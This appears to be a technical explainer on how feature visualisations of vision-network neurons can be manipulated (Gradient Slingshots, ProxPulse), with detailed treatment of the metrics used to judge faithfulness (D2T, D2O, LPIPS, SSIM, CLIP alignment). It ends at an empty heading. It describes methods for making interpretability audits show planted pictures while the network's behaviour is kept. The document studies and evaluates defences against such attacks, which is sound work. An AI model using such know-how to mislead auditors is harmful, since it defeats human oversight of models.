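# Measuring whether a manipulated neuron visualisation is still faithful

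## What a neuron visualisation shows and how it can be falsified

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image intended to show what one neuron in an image-recognition network responds to. Researchers make these images because a trained network consists of millions of learned numbers, and reading those numbers doesn't reveal which neuron detects fur and which detects wheels. The technique is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and some researchers have proposed using it to audit networks before anyone relies on them. However, someone who controls a network can alter it so that a neuron's visualisation shows an unrelated picture while the neuron still responds to photographs much as before. To judge how an alteration has changed a visualisation, researchers measure how closely it resembles other images, using methods that range from pixel-by-pixel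 comparison to scores from a second neural network.

### Neurons and activation maximisation

A vision network receives an image as an array of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it computes. After training, the computation leading to the neuron is fixed, so we can treat the neuron as a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a number $f(x)$. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position of the image, a unit is called a channel and produces a grid of numbers. Researchers reduce this grid to one value, for instance by taking its average or maximum. The function $f$ can also represent a direction, which is a weighted combination of several neurons. In the last layer of a classifier, each neuron stands for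 one class, such as "cat" or "wolf spider", so people know what it should respond to. Neurons in earlier layers have no such labels, so visualisations of them are the most useful and the hardest to check.

The idea behind the technique goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, who reasoned that the input which drives a neuron hardest could be a good first description of what the neuron does. They called the search for it activation maximisation:

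$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f(x)$$

Here $x^*$ is the image in the set $\mathcal{X}$ that gives the highest activation. Erhan and colleagues also fixed the overall magnitude of $x$. Without some limit, the activation of a neuron that adds up weighted pixels would keep rising with the contrast, even though the pattern stayed the same. The formula does not specify $\mathcal{X}$, and the two usual choices produce quite different kinds of picture.

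If $\mathcal{X}$ is a collection of photographs, one can simply run every photograph through the network, sort them by the neuron's activation and keep the highest few, called the neuron's natural top images. These images are real and often varied, and the same pass also finds photographs that activate the neuron moderately or not at all.

A photograph can contain several things that might activate a neuron. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) recorded the activations of a standard classifier's "Siberian husky" neuron over the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The photograph with the highest activation belonged to the class "dogsled" and showed several dogs, but snowy backgrounds also seemed to raise the activation. That photograph alone could not show whether the neuron was responding to the dogs or the snow. A collection may also lack the concept a neuron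 responds to. *DORA* gives the example of a neuron that responds to *Star Wars* imagery in CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. ImageNet has no such images, so the neuron's top ImageNet photographs suggest the wrong concept, while its synthetic image suggests the right one.

### Synthesising an image

The other choice for $\mathcal{X}$ is the space of all possible images. Nobody can list those, so the search becomes a climb. It starts from an image of random noise, $x^{(0)}$. At each step a program computes the gradient $\nabla f$, the change in the pixels that raises the activation fastest, and moves the image a little way in that direction:

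$$x^{(i+1)} = x^{(i)} + \epsilon \, \nabla f(x^{(i)})$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran 2,560 steps per image in *Feature Visualization*, which set the modern style of these images. They argued that synthesising images can separate what causes a neuron to activate from what merely accompanies that cause in photographs.

Such a climb ends on a local peak, where every small change lowers the activation. $f$ may have many peaks, and the starting noise determines which one the climb reaches. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per neuron on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on tiny patches of natural images, and to their surprise most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Results vary more in larger modern networks. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model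 of brain responses. Repeated runs for a face-selective region all gave something face-like, but the run with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. Even runs with identical starting noise diverged because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware. A neuron therefore has many possible visualisations, and the result of a comparison that uses only one may be due to chance.

Maximising a neuron's activation without restrictions rarely produces an image a person can interpret. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that it often produces high-frequency artefacts, fine-grained noise like that in adversarial examples (images with small changes that make a network misclassify them). The network responds strongly to this noise, although nothing like it occurs in photographs. Getting readable images requires restricting the search, and Olah and colleagues sort the restrictions into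 three families. Frequency penalties suppress fine-grained variation, but they also suppress real edges. Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes can build up. Learned priors confine the search to images that a separate generative model considers plausible. They give the most photorealistic results, but it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly warns that hand-designed restrictions in general may introduce biases from outside the network.

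A visualisation that has not been manipulated can also mislead. Olah and colleagues show a neuron whose plain visualisation looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they optimised for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element was mostly the texture of fur. The natural images that activated the neuron most supported this, as one was a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

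### Changing the picture without changing the neuron

Activation maximisation finds one point of a function, which constrains the rest of the function very little. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2024) proves a formal version of this, in which a user sees the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, and must predict $f(x)$ for a new image. For neural networks in general, and even for convex functions, no method can guarantee an accurate prediction. The user cannot even be sure whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum, because another function always has the same two extremes but behaves differently in between. This is a worst-case result, so a typical visualisation may still be right, but the visualisation alone does not guarantee how the neuron responds to other images.

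The optimisation that produces a visualisation starts from random noise and ends at a synthetic image, passing through images unlike any photograph. Ordinary networks already process such images differently from real ones. An alteration can therefore change how a network responds to these images while barely changing its accuracy, the share of test photographs it classifies correctly. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the visualisations of every neuron in the last layer of Inception-V1, a well-known classifier, and accuracy fell from 69.146% to 68.744%. In another network, ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same visualisation without changing accuracy. Both experiments required extra components in the network, which an auditor could notice by inspecting the architecture.

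In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) obtained a comparable effect without changing the architecture. After their alteration, the visualisation of ResNet-50's "wolf spider" neuron moved towards a picture of a Dalmatian, and accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%. They also measured the neuron's AUROC, the probability that it activates more on a random image of its concept than on a random other image. This was 1.00 both before and after the alteration, so the neuron still picked out wolf spiders despite its changed visualisation.

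### What else may have changed

Even in the cleanest case, where only the synthetic image is meant to change, the natural top images may not stay exactly the same. In two smaller networks that Bareeva and colleagues altered, the four highest-ranking photographs kept their meaning, but the top 100 changed. The overlap between the old and new lists, measured as shared images divided by all images in either list, was 0.55 in one network and 0.30 in the other, or about 71 and 46 shared photographs out of 100. Bareeva and colleagues call this overlap substantial, and it is far above chance because the test sets contained thousands of images. An auditor who expected identical lists would still raise a false alarm.

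In other cases the natural top images change too. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) altered whole layers of AlexNet, an older classifier, until most channels shared the same top photographs and nearly the same synthetic image. Someone using the photographs to check the synthetic image would have found that they agreed. Yet in the last convolutional layer, a few photographs had moved to the top of each channel's ranking while the rest stayed in largely the same order, as measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. The researchers concluded that the channels' behaviour had changed only slightly.

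The effect on accuracy is less settled. When Bareeva and colleagues tried this rival method on the wolf spider neuron, accuracy dropped to 69.03% in one setting and 58.51% in another, low enough for any buyer of the network to notice. An attack can also change only the natural top images. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) replaced these images for every channel of an AlexNet layer, and accuracy fell by less than half a percent. According to the 2024 paper, that kind of change does not carry over to the synthetic images.

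Finally, the neuron may have changed its function. Its responses then differ across real images in general, and a former wolf spider neuron no longer separates wolf spiders from everything else. Only in this case can a new visualisation be accurate, although it can still be false. If retraining has turned the neuron into a Dalmatian detector, an image of a Dalmatian is accurate, and the old image of a spider no longer is. Bareeva and colleagues call the distinction between a changed explanation and a changed neuron critical, because an experiment that overlooks it may count an accurate visualisation as a successful deception.

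The accuracy of the whole network cannot show whether a neuron has kept its function, because after an alteration another channel may take over that function and leave the network's outputs unchanged. Nanfack and colleagues named this the whack-a-mole problem in their 2023 paper. The difference between a neuron with a few new top images and a neuron with a new function is one of degree, and depends on how far down the image ranking the change reaches.

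### Faithfulness

A visualisation is faithful if it shows what the neuron responds to on real images. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the word in nearly the same sense for verbal labels, meaning that the concept given to a neuron should represent the neuron's underlying function. Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if one can change a unit's visualisation without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. Their formula describes a slightly different case, in which two units behave differently but share one visualisation. A checker has reason to worry about both. The test data must be relevant because on ImageNet alone the *Star Wars* neuron would seem to have some other function or none.

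An image can look realistic, resemble the manipulator's target image or resemble the old visualisation without being faithful. Much of an image's realism comes from the restrictions on the search, and Geirhos and colleagues could make units with quite different functions display the Mona Lisa. Likeness to the target image shows that the manipulation changed the visualisation as intended, but whether the picture is false depends on whether the neuron kept its old function. Likeness to the old visualisation is evidence of faithfulness only if the old one was faithful and the neuron has not changed since. A second image of a dog's head would closely match the plain visualisation of the fur neuron and mislead in the same way.

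The formula for the distance between two images does not contain $f$, so what the distance measures about the neuron depends entirely on which image the visualisation is compared with. This is why Bareeva and colleagues report both a distance to the target image and a distance to the original network's visualisations.

### What the checker has to work with

Researchers who test a defence against manipulation have usually carried out the manipulation themselves. They have the original network, the altered one and the target image, so they can make any comparison they need. For example, they can generate a hundred visualisations from each network and confirm separately that the neuron kept its function.

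An outside auditor usually receives one network without its history, so they have no earlier visualisation to compare with and do not know which picture, if any, someone has planted. If the suspect network is a modified copy of a public one, the auditor can download the original for comparison. Nanfack and colleagues (2023) describe a scenario in which the maker can alter the model before handing it over, and the regulator may lack labels for the attribute on which the model is biased, such as gender. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a startup that hides part of its model's behaviour from a regulator, although they say they do not know whether this will become realistic.

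The auditor has access to the network's internals, which gradient ascent requires, and can run the ascent differently from how a manipulator expected. Bareeva and colleagues found that this helps in some cases. Random transformations during the ascent restored the "cat" picture in one altered network, but the same transformations failed when combined with two other common adjustments. The auditor can also collect photographs and observe how the neuron responds to them. If the model's training data are secret, though, the collection may lack examples of the neuron's hidden concept.

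## Choosing what to compare the visualisation with

A perceptual distance measures how different two images look and is designed to agree with human judgement. It can be used to compare the suspect visualisation with a reference image, which can be the manipulator's target image, a visualisation from the original network, or one of the natural images that activate the neuron most. CLIP can also compare an image with a sentence, so a written description can serve as the reference. The same visualisation may be close to one reference and far from another, and few checkers have all four.

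*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations of AI models, notes that the measure of a manipulation's success depends on how the attack is set up. Targeted attacks push the explanation towards one chosen in advance, so the obvious reference is the target image.

### The target image

In the January 2024 preprint of their paper, Bareeva and colleagues measured how far an altered network's visualisations were from the target. They used LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from the internal features of a pretrained image classifier, on which lower means more alike. Because runs of the gradient ascent differ, they ran it $Q = 100$ times and took the average, the distance to target (D2T):

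$$\text{D2T} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} d(v_i, t)$$

Here $v_i$ is the altered network's visualisation from run $i$, $t$ is the target image and $d$ is the LPIPS distance.

A D2T of 0.25 means little until we know how far the original network's visualisations were from the same target. The version that Bareeva and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2025 gives this starting value for several networks. In a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs, the visualisations of the "cat" neuron were already at 0.25 from the target, a picture of the word "FAKE", before any manipulation. For ResNet-50's wolf spider neuron and a target picture of a Dalmatian, the distance was 0.69 before manipulation and 0.59 after it. The unmanipulated small network was therefore much closer to its target than the manipulated ResNet-50 was to its own, so the useful measure is the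 drop from the starting value. ResNet-50's drop of 0.10 went with a picture in which the dog's eyes and fur pattern were visible, though not the whole composition.

A low D2T also doesn't show that the neuron kept its function. In the 2025 experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Bareeva and colleagues altered the "zero" neuron to varying degrees. The visualisations came closest to the target, with a D2T of 0.03 to 0.04, in three networks where the neuron's AUROC had fallen from 1.00 to between 0.54 and 0.87. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Judged by D2T alone, these would be the most successful deceptions in the series, but the neuron had partly or almost wholly stopped telling zeros from other digits.

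D2T is a good measure of whether an attack worked in an experiment. It is of little use for finding attacks outside experiments, because an outside auditor lacks the target image and could at most try guesses.

### Visualisations from the original network

The preprint's other measure, the distance to original (D2O), compares the new visualisations with the old ones. A run on the altered network has no natural partner among the runs on the original, so the average covers every possible pair:

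$$\text{D2O} = \frac{1}{Q^2}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\sum_{j=1}^{Q} d(v_i, u_j)$$

Here $u_j$ is the original network's visualisation from run $j$. With $Q = 100$, D2O is an average over 10,000 distances. Even an unaltered copy of the network would score above zero, because separate runs differ. A D2O is therefore low if it is close to the usual distance between two runs on the original.

Both sets of images have to come from the same kind of ascent. If only one set comes from an ascent with random transformations, part of D2O will reflect that difference rather than the manipulation. Bareeva and colleagues used the same settings when they compared a network before and after manipulation.

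The experimenter can always compute D2O, but an auditor can do so only with a copy of the original network.

Comparing a neuron only with its own past can exaggerate a change. If retraining makes two channels in a layer swap functions (a case of the whack-a-mole problem), both have a high D2O, although each visualisation may still be faithful. To allow for this, Nanfack and colleagues (2024) compared each new visualisation with all the old ones from its layer, then compared the best match with the match to the same channel's old visualisation.

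The original network also provides a control, because neurons that nobody meant to change should look the same in both networks. In the 2025 version, Bareeva and colleagues checked ten other output neurons of the ResNet-50 with the altered wolf spider neuron. For each, they compared one visualisation with 100 from the original network and 100 from the altered one, using CLIP similarity (higher means more alike). For nine neurons, the two averages were within 0.03. For "hammerhead", the average was 0.95 for the original network and 0.82 for the altered one, where results varied widely between runs. They conclude that the other neurons' visualisations showed virtually no difference, which seems fair for nine of the ten.

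### Reading the two distances together

D2T and D2O are more informative together. If the neuron has kept its function and its old visualisation was faithful, the four combinations can be interpreted as follows.

| | Near the original's visualisations | Far from the original's visualisations |
|---|---|---|
| Near the target | The target and the old picture look alike, so the distances can't tell them apart | The planted picture is showing |
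| Far from the target | The old picture is still there, or has come back | The visualisation shows something else, or nothing recognisable |

A visualisation can be far from both the original picture and the planted one, and this case is easy to overlook. Someone testing a defence wants D2T to go up, but it goes up whether the defence has restored the original picture or only ruined the planted one.

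In the January 2024 preprint, Bareeva and colleagues saw both outcomes when they tested a defence that applies random transformations during the ascent. They tested it on two small altered networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on MNIST.

| | Original network's distance to target | D2T, plain ascent | D2O, plain ascent | D2T, with transformations | D2O, with transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
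| CIFAR-10 | 0.266 | 0.0705 | 0.2138 | 0.2692 | 0.0730 |
| MNIST | 0.148 | 0.1581 | 0.1661 | 0.2699 | 0.2922 |

On CIFAR-10, plain ascent produced a picture near the target and far from the original. Adding the transformations restored the "cat" picture and reversed the two distances. The distance to the target (D2T) rose to almost exactly its value for the original network, and the distance to the original (D2O) fell by about two thirds.

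On MNIST, D2T rose to nearly the same value, 0.2699, but D2O also rose, from 0.1661 to 0.2922. The defence had removed the target but left the visualisation even further from the original than the manipulation had. Anyone who compared only D2T would wrongly conclude that the defence had worked equally well on both networks.

In the MNIST row, the altered network's D2T under the plain ascent was 0.1581, slightly higher than the original network's distance of 0.148, so the LPIPS figures do not show that the target was ever there. Other measures detect the target better on such images. In the 2025 version's main MNIST experiment, SSIM, a score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images, rose from 0.04 to 0.75 against the target, while LPIPS only fell from 0.15 to 0.11. The LPIPS figures for MNIST are therefore weaker evidence that the target disappeared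 than that the original failed to return.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. By 2025 Bareeva and colleagues had manipulated larger networks, including ResNet-50. They used random transformations from the start when making the visualisations, and the planted content still appeared. The detection test in the 2025 version uses real images instead.

### The neuron's top photographs

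Of the four references, only the natural top images come from the neuron's behaviour on real images, and an auditor can find them without the original network or the target image.

The difficulty is that a synthetic image doesn't look much like a photograph even when nobody has tampered with it. Geirhos and colleagues measured how large the gap is inside an ordinary Inception-V1. They took neurons from the last layer, whose classes are known, and passed two kinds of image through the network: photographs of a class and the visualisation for that class. At each layer they computed the rank correlation between the two sets of activations. To give the result a scale, they did the same for pairs of photographs from one class and pairs from different classes:

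$$r = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{vis}}$ is the similarity between the visualisation and photographs of its class, $s_{\text{same}}$ is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means the network processes the visualisation like another photograph of its class, and a value of 0 means the network processes it like a photograph of a different class.

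Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, $r$ was close to 0. A visualisation for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues take this as evidence that visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images. It also means that a large distance between a visualisation and the neuron's top photographs isn't enough to show manipulation, since an unmanipulated visualisation may be just as far from them.

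Their two baselines also work for perceptual distances. An auditor can check whether the visualisation is closer to the neuron's top photographs than to randomly chosen ones. The distances among the top photographs show how close a match the auditor could hope for. If a supposed wolf spider visualisation is no closer to the neuron's top photographs than to random ones, or is closer to photographs of dogs, the mismatch needs explaining. The check works better with an outside model such as CLIP than with the suspect network's own activations, because whoever altered the network may also have altered those.

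Bareeva and colleagues use the photographs differently in their 2025 detection test. They compare a neuron's top photographs before and after the alteration and expect their meaning to stay the same, since a neuron that now responds most strongly to other subjects has probably lost its function. This test doesn't involve the synthetic image, and in this form it requires the original network. An auditor without the original can still compare the suspect network's top photographs with the visualisation and notice that the photographs show wolf spiders while the visualisation shows a dog.

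Photographs can be manipulated too, as the altered AlexNet showed. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining visualisations with dataset samples, but warn that even the combination may be unreliable for this reason.

### A written description

An auditor often cares more about what a visualisation shows than about how closely it resembles a particular picture. Bareeva and colleagues altered a large CLIP network so that the visualisation of its "assault rifle" feature would show a gentoo penguin. The result was clearly a different penguin from the one in the target image, though of the same species and in a similar pose, and that difference doesn't matter to an auditor.

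Label alignment measures how closely a visualisation matches a concept, using the cosine similarity in CLIP's embedding space between the visualisation and a sentence such as "an image of a wolf spider". For neurons in the last layer of a classifier, the public class names describe the true concept, so an auditor needs neither the original network nor the target. For a neuron in a hidden layer, someone first has to work out what the neuron detects, for instance from its top photographs, and any mistake will affect the score. An auditor who doesn't have the manipulator's target picture can still describe the target from the visualisation, for example by writing "an image of a dalmatian" if it shows a spotted dog.

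The scores cover a narrow range, so one should compare the scores of two descriptions rather than judge a single score. The original wolf spider visualisations scored 0.29 with the wolf spider sentence and 0.23 with the Dalmatian sentence. After the manipulation, the scores were 0.23 and 0.31. Bareeva and colleagues repeated this with the first ten output neurons of ResNet-50, from "tench" to "ostrich", always with the Dalmatian as the target. In every case, the true description scored higher before the manipulation and the Dalmatian description scored higher after it.

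The comparison can go wrong on small or abstract pictures even when nothing has been altered. The unaltered visualisations of the MNIST "zero" neuron scored 0.27 with "an image of zero" and 0.29 with "an image of a cross symbol", which was the target. An auditor relying on label alignment would have suspected a network that had not been manipulated.

Comparisons with a written description and with the target image can also give conflicting results about whether a manipulation succeeded, and neither is consistently right. In the small CIFAR-10 network with the target "FAKE", the altered visualisation looked almost identical to the target, and LPIPS fell from 0.25 to 0.16, but the score with "an image of the word fake" stayed at 0.24. For the "broccoli" neuron of a vision transformer (not a convolutional network), the target was a photograph of sea lions on rocks, and the altered visualisation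 showed a rocky scene with sea-lion-like figures. LPIPS hardly moved, from 0.73 to 0.74, and CLIP similarity to the target image went from 0.51 to 0.50, but the score with the sea lion description rose from 0.23 to 0.29. Someone who measured only similarity to the target image would have recorded this attack as a failure.

### Damage that doesn't lead to the target

All these measures have to work even when a visualisation becomes misleading without coming to resemble anything in particular. In their 2023 work on top photographs, Nanfack and colleagues distinguish attacks that replace the current category of image with a chosen one from attacks that only aim to remove the current one. The second kind has no target image, so D2T can't be computed. An attack that does have a target can also miss it and still ruin the visualisation.

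For example, in the 2025 version of the Gradient Slingshots paper, Bareeva and colleagues applied ProxPulse, the method Nanfack and colleagues had used to alter AlexNet, to the wolf spider neuron in two settings. They compared the results with the same Dalmatian. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

| | CLIP similarity to target image | LPIPS to target image | Alignment with target description | Alignment with true description |
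|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| ProxPulse, one setting | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| ProxPulse, other setting | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Gradient Slingshots | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

In the first ProxPulse setting, both comparisons with the target image suggest that the attack failed. CLIP similarity didn't change, and LPIPS rose from 0.69 to 1.06, so the new picture was less like the Dalmatian than the original spider had been. Yet alignment with the true description fell from 0.29 to 0.24, almost as low as the 0.23 that Gradient Slingshots reached by planting a dog. The spread between runs was 0.02 before and 0.01 after, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. The neuron still responded to wolf spiders as reliably as before, with an AUROC of 1.00, but its visualisation looked much less like one.

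Damaging the network doesn't always have this effect, as the other ProxPulse setting shows. Accuracy fell much further there, but the visualisation stayed about as close to the wolf spider description as before. An observer couldn't have used either the accuracy or the distance to the target to identify which of the two networks had the spoiled visualisation.

The comparison doesn't include a distance to the original network's visualisations. That distance would probably have been high in the first setting, since LPIPS to the target changed so much. An auditor without the original network would have to rely on the neuron's true description to detect the change, and that description was available only because the neuron is in the last layer.

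Nanfack and colleagues judged ProxPulse by computing the CLIP similarity between the visualisations of different channels in the same layer, which requires only the network, not the target or a description. In the last convolutional layer of the altered AlexNet, the average similarity was 0.983, against 0.872 and 0.911 in two networks where their earlier attacks had aimed only at the top photographs. Such a high average is suspicious because the channels of a layer normally detect different things. The measure works because the attack gave nearly every channel the same picture. A change to one neuron among a thousand, like the planted Dalmatian, would barely affect the average.

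## How the distances are computed

In the first ProxPulse setting, LPIPS showed a large change in the visualisations and CLIP similarity showed none, although both compared the same pictures with the same target. Their results can differ because each measure turns images into a different set of numbers before comparing them. MSE uses pixels, and SSIM uses statistics of small regions. LPIPS uses activations inside a pretrained classifier, compared at each grid position. CLIP similarity and DreamSim reduce the whole image to an embedding, a single list of numbers with no separate entries for separate places.

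### Mean squared error

Take two images $x$ and $y$ of the same size, each with $N$ pixel values between 0 and 1. (A colour image has three values per pixel.) The mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE}(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

The distance is the average squared difference between corresponding values in the two images. It is 0 for identical images and reaches its maximum of 1 only when every value flips between black and white.

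The MSE can be large between two images that look almost the same. Let $x$ be an image of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, so that each row reads 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Let $y$ be the same pattern moved one pixel to the right, so that each row reads 1, 0, 1, 0. Every pixel differs by 1, so the MSE is 1, the highest possible value. A plain grey image, with 0.5 everywhere, differs from $x$ by 0.5 at each pixel, so its MSE is 0.25. By this measure the grey image is much closer to $x$ than $y$ is, though most people would struggle to tell $x$ and $y$ apart. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, give one-pixel shifts and small rotations as classic examples of invisible changes that sharply increase pixel distances.

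The formula treats every pixel as independent of its neighbours. If we scrambled the pixels of both images in the same way, the MSE would not change, even though nobody could recognise either picture. Blurring an image changes its appearance a lot but its pixel distance only a little, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*.

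MSE works when the altered network reproduces the target in the same position. Bareeva and colleagues got near-perfect copies of their targets in the small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, so a pixel comparison is reasonable there. It is much less useful for their larger networks because the planted content no longer lines up with the target.

### Structural similarity

SSIM comes from Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, who assumed that human vision is highly adapted for extracting structure from a scene. Instead of single pixels, it compares small windows. For each window, one computes the mean of the pixel values in both images ($\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$), their variances ($\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$) and their covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which is positive if the two images get lighter and darker in the same places:

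$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure together. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The window then slides across the image, and the final score is the average over all its positions.

SSIM penalises some changes less than MSE does. If a region's average brightness rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the second fraction stays at 1 and the first falls only to about 0.98. But SSIM compares each window with the window at the same place in the other image, so it fails on the stripes too. Both striped images have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Their covariance is −0.25 because one is dark wherever the other is light, so the score is close to −1. The grey image has no variance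 and no covariance with the stripes, so it scores about 0 and again counts as the better match.

The example also shows that SSIM can be negative, although Bareeva and colleagues describe it as ranging from 0 to 1. Negative scores rarely matter in practice, but they can appear when a visualisation inverts light and dark.

Zhang and colleagues note that SSIM was not designed for cases where geometric distortion is a large factor. They also compared it with distances computed from a neural network's features. When two images were far apart by the network's features but close by SSIM, one of them was usually blurred. With correlated noise, the distance from the network's features tended to be smaller than the SSIM distance. Both differences matter for feature visualisations, which often contain fine repeated texture and seldom have the clean edges of a photograph.

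### LPIPS step by step

LPIPS, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, also averages squared differences. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) describes it as a weighted MSE between normalised feature maps. A feature map is the grid of activations that one channel produces.

1. Pass both images through the same pretrained classifier and record the activations at several layers. Layer $l$ has $C_l$ channels on a grid of $H_l \times W_l$ positions.
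2. At each position, treat the $C_l$ activations as a vector and divide it by its length, so that every vector has length 1.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight.
4. Subtract one image's vector from the other's, square the differences and add them up over the channels.
5. Average the result over all positions in the layer, then add up the layers.

In one formula:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot(\hat{x}^l_{hw}-\hat{y}^l_{hw})\right\rVert_2^2$$

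Here $\hat{x}^l_{hw}$ is the normalised vector for image $x$ at position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, $w_l$ is the list of channel weights, and $\odot$ means channel-by-channel multiplication.

Suppose the classifier had only one layer, with two channels and a single position. Image A produces the activations (3, 4) and image B produces (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, and dividing by it gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). If the channel weights are 1 and 0.5, the weighted vectors are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.3). The differences are −0.2 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Since there is only one position to average over and one layer to add, the LPIPS distance is also 0.05.

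A third image with activations of (6, 8) would be at distance 0 from A, because its activations also become (0.6, 0.8). LPIPS therefore compares only the proportions of the channels' responses at each position, not their strength. Even activations as weak as (0.03, 0.04) become (0.6, 0.8), so faint background texture in a visualisation can count as much as a boldly drawn object.

The average in the last step stops layers with large grids from dominating. For an image 224 pixels wide, AlexNet's first layer has 55 × 55 positions and its last convolutional layer has 13 × 13. Without the average, the first layer would contribute almost eighteen times as many terms per channel.

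Zhang and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and learned the weights from human judgements of similarity. They did not allow negative weights, because a larger difference in a feature should never reduce the distance between two images. In the AlexNet version, about half of the 1,152 channel weights are exactly zero, with the share falling from 79.7% in the first layer to 27.7% in the fifth. A channel with zero weight adds nothing directly to the sum, but it still counts towards the vector's length in step 2. For example, if two channels have weights of 1 and 0, and their activations are (3, 4) for one image and (3, 0) for the other, the first channel's values become 0.6 and 1 after step 2. The distance is therefore 0.16, although only the zero-weight channel's activation changed.

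The position of the weights in the formula can cause errors when implementing LPIPS from scratch. Zhang and colleagues put them inside the square, while the weighted-MSE version puts them outside. The two forms are equivalent only if the outside weights are the squares of the inside ones. In the example above, moving 0.5 outside without squaring it would give 0.06 instead of 0.05.

### Why LPIPS needs a square root

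People expect a distance to obey the triangle inequality, which states that the direct route from one point to another is never longer than a detour through a third. LPIPS breaks this rule, and its formula shows why. Take all the weighted, normalised activations of an image, divide those of each layer by $\sqrt{H_lW_l}$ and join them into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The sums in the formula then collapse into

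$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y)=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert_2^2$$

LPIPS is the square of the straight-line distance between the points that $\phi$ assigns to two images. The classifier and its weights are fixed, so $\phi$ places every image at a definite point in the same space. Straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality, so $\sqrt{\text{LPIPS}}$ does too, but LPIPS itself may not.

For instance, suppose three images have the two-channel vectors (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1), and both weights equal 1. The LPIPS distance from the middle image to each of the others is about 0.59, so the route through the middle image totals about 1.17, which is less than the direct distance of 2 between the outer images. After taking the square root of each distance, the route through the middle image totals 1.53 and the direct distance is 1.41, so the direct route is shorter, as it should be.

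*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) states that perceptual metrics generally don't satisfy the triangle inequality. This is true of LPIPS as people usually report it, but the square root of LPIPS does satisfy the inequality.

The repair lets a checker work out what one distance implies about another. In the preprint's CIFAR-10 experiment, the original visualisations were 0.266 from the target and the altered ones 0.0705. The square roots are 0.516 and 0.266. The root of the distance between altered and original visualisations must therefore be at least 0.516 − 0.266 = 0.250, which puts D2O at 0.063 or more. The measured D2O was 0.2138. Subtracting the raw LPIPS values would have given a minimum of 0.196, which is not guaranteed to hold, although the measured D2O is above it. The calculation holds for averages over all pairs of runs if one averages the LPIPS values before taking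 the root.

Taking square roots before or after averaging can also change which network ranks closer to the target. Suppose two runs on one network have LPIPS distances of 0.01 and 0.49 from a target, and two runs on another network both have 0.20. The averages are 0.25 and 0.20, so the second network seems closer. If we take the roots first, the averages are 0.40 and 0.45, and the first network seems closer. Averaging the squared distances gives extra weight to the runs that ended far away. Both orders are valid, but figures computed in different orders can't be compared.

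Even with the square root, two different images can have a distance of 0, since $\phi$ can send them to the same point. Kettunen and colleagues examined how LPIPS responds to tiny changes to ten images. Among changes of equal size in pixel terms, the most influential altered LPIPS about 112 million times as much as the least influential. Some changes to an image therefore barely affect LPIPS, which is one reason why deliberate attacks on it succeed.

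### CLIP similarity and label alignment

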